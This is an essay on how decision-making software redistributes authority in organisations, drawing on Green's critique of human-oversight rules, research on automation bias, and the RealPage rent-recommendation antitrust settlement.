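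| Contractors | Daily influence over a client's rules, and knowledge the client lacks | Little, unless the client owns the code and the logs |
| Middle managers | Time, and perhaps a part in setting the bounds | The regular review at which they used to set the rule |
| Frontline staff | Time for unusual cases | The discretion to soften or correct a rule |
| People affected | Protection from one official's prejudices | Advance knowledge of the rule, and someone who can make an exception |

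The wider the bounds, the more the objective determines the policy. If the benefits office lets its threshold move only between 0.29 and 0.31, whoever chose those limits has largely set the policy. If the threshold can be anything from 0 to 1, the person who wrote the objective has far more influence.

Middle managers may lose knowledge as well as power. The manager in version A knew about the seasonal workers around 0.28 because she reviewed the threshold and saw the results. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior who delegates formal authority has less incentive to stay informed. After a few years of automatic changes, the office might have nobody who can recognise a bad threshold, and the manager's right to object would be less useful.

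In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring staff to oversee an algorithm shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to operators with little power over it. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) note that public officials use algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, and that ethicists worry officials will follow them for fear of being punished if they don't.

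Uniform treatment does benefit the people affected. No program would have cut the girl's grant because she could sew, unless someone had written that rule into it or trained it on those old decisions. But the driver who could prove that a sign was missing was worse off after the change.

### Whether a human approver keeps control

Governments often respond to these concerns by requiring a person to approve or correct an algorithm's output. Green examined 41 documents with such provisions: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed risk-assessment tools. Some of these provisions restrict solely automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. Their conditions, such as the power to override the result, are much like those in the British regulator's draft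 guidance.

Green concludes from research in several fields that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. Many defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. Explanations sometimes make matters worse by increasing people's trust in incorrect advice.

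People who do overrule an algorithm often do it badly. American judges frequently reject a risk assessment's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raises the number of people in detention. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Green's view, the judges' use of discretion typically made outcomes worse.

A manager who frequently overrules software does not necessarily control it. If a program proposes 100 changes, ten of them bad, and a manager who can't tell good from bad rejects 20, her choices are no better than random. On average, she rejects two bad changes and 18 good ones, so eight of the 80 she approves are bad, which is still 10%. Her record would look independent under official guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, even though her review did not reduce the share of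 bad changes.

The evidence on over-reliance is mixed. Green himself cites an evaluation of the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Neither experiment found evidence of automation bias. In the second, however, participants were inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. An approver who did the same would let unfair predictions through for reasons unrelated to trust in computers.

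In six other experiments, reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. That does not prove over-reliance, since algorithms often do give better advice. These studies make it unsafe to assume either that approvers will accept everything or that they will resist. People more consistently have difficulty telling good advice from bad.

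The share of the work that software does may also matter. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because officials relied on it too heavily. Having software do most of a task and expecting a person to notice the rest may therefore be worse than full automation, at least when the law is clear enough to program.

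Green also finds a contradiction in the idea that an official can use an algorithm without giving up any control. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge would have done anyway, and that a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them.

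Most of this evidence concerns judgements about individual cases, which is a different task from approving a new threshold. Unlike a police officer looking at a face on a screen, a manager who reviews one change a week has time to simulate its effects. But the manager has no single person's file to compare with the proposal, and a mistake may affect hundreds of people.

Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they justify it in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. For version C, the office would give managers a mixture of sound and deliberately faulty thresholds and publish how many of the faulty ones they caught. If they caught few, the office would have to improve the program, narrow its bounds or abandon the plan, rather than rely on a manager's signature.

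### RealPage and recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who keep the formal right to set them. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage and several large property managers. The plaintiffs alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and that RealPage discouraged landlords from setting prices independently, according to *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (National Mortgage Professional, 2025) reports that the complaint also alleged that some features limited price cuts.

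A software feature can shift real authority without taking away anyone's right to decide. For example, a hypothetical landlord with many empty flats would do best to cut the rent from $2,000 to $1,850, but her software recommends cuts of at most $20 a week. She could enter $1,850 at any time, but if she follows the recommendations, the rent takes eight weeks to reach that level. If the software also accepts its own recommendations automatically unless she objects, it is changing the rent rather than advising her on it.

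The acceptance rate for software recommendations depends on what counts as acceptance, and it doesn't show what landlords would have charged without the software. If landlords accept 60 of 100 recommended rents exactly and change another 30 by less than $10 on a $2,000 rent, a supplier could put the rate at 60% and a critic could put it at 90%.

Landlords may also have been content to give up some control, since the software was designed to produce the profitable rents they wanted. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, their interests were closely aligned. If the allegations are right, the cost fell on tenants, who had no say in the arrangement. The Justice Department insists that "competing companies must make independent pricing decisions", but rivals who follow one supplier's advice may be less independent than each believes, a problem that one organisation's approval process could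 not solve. Rico (2025) reports that critics called the practice illegal "algorithmic collusion".

RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage would stop using other landlords' confidential data to set daily rents, and some of the data for training its models would have to be at least a year old, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*. Real Estate News (2025) reports that RealPage would also not use geographic models narrower than a state, would remove or redesign the features that limit price cuts, would stop surveying the market for sensitive information, and would cooperate with the government's case against the property managers. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price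 fixing case* (2025).

RealPage would pay no penalty under the settlement, and the federal allegations against it remained unproven. The company stressed that the agreement contained no finding or admission of wrongdoing, and said its software could operate in "compliance with the views of federal antitrust enforcers". The settlement still needed a judge's approval when ProPublica reported it, and it did not end the separate lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee.

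The listed terms mostly change the software's data and limits. They do not require landlords to examine more recommendations, which would probably have achieved little because landlords could not have seen which competitor's figures had gone into a recommended rent. But landlords may still accept most recommendations, and the supplier may keep much of its influence over rents even if the data are public or old.

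### The case that leaders gain control

The comparison so far has assumed a manager who studies and understands every change, which few organisations have. Aghion and Tirole remark that a president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions, and Lipsky's caseworkers made their own policy every day. Leaders may have more control over software than they had over people.

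Bovens and Zouridis describe the fully automated agency as the high point of legal and rational authority, because it leaves officials little room to act on their own preferences. If a minister tells 200 caseworkers to stop reviewing seasonal workers for irregular earnings alone, some will comply at once, some will misread the instruction and some will carry on as before. She may not learn this for a year. A program would stop those reviews from the following Monday, and she could check its log to see whether it had.

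Checking a fixed procedure also differs from checking people. If a manager examines one in ten of the decisions made by 200 people, she learns a little about each person. If she examines one in ten of the changes made by a single fixed procedure, a fault she finds in one change probably affects others too, and she can correct them all together. Leaving nine in ten changes unexamined is therefore less of a problem than it would be with people. This argument is weaker for a language model, which may treat two similar cases differently.

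But software follows the written instruction, which may not be what the leader meant. If the program's definition of a seasonal worker left out people paid by the day, a sensible caseworker might have extended the exemption to them, but the program would not, and its log would show perfect compliance. Robodebt also applied its rule uniformly, which gave leaders control over how a bad policy was carried out.

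The argument is most convincing for a system like version C, if the organisation's leaders choose the objective and the bounds and can recompute every change. It is much weaker if a contractor makes those choices or nobody can reconstruct the reasoning. Either way, caseworkers and middle managers lose discretion. The disagreement is about whether that discretion goes to the organisation's leaders or to whoever builds and maintains the software.

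### Evidence that would settle the question

An organisation could measure the software's influence by experiment. It would show some managers the program's real recommendation and others a version moved slightly, by an amount too small to do harm, and then calculate

influence = average difference in final settings / average difference in recommendations

If the recommendations differ by 0.02 and the thresholds that managers approve differ by 0.018, the influence is 0.018 / 0.02, or 0.9. A manager who forms her own view would produce a figure closer to 0. A high figure could also reflect justified trust in good software, so the organisation would also need to put a few plainly bad proposals in a test copy and count how many the managers reject.

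A ministry could test whether leaders gain control by choosing half of its benefits offices at random to use software that adjusts thresholds, then giving all the offices the same new instruction, such as to reduce payment errors. If the software gives leaders more control, the offices using it should carry out the instruction sooner and more consistently. The ministry would have to measure errors with an independent audit of random claims. If the software's own figures improved but the audit showed no change, leaders would have gained control only over the reported figures.

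Aghion and Tirole suggest some signs of real authority that are easier to check, including how often superiors overrule subordinates, whom the decisions benefit, and whose favour people seek. They warn that a low count of overruled proposals can mislead, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may not make the proposal at all. The count can also mislead if designers tune software to propose only changes that managers have accepted before. It is harder to disguise whose favour people seek. If a department that wants a different threshold goes to the contractor's engineers instead of the director, the engineers probably have the real authority.
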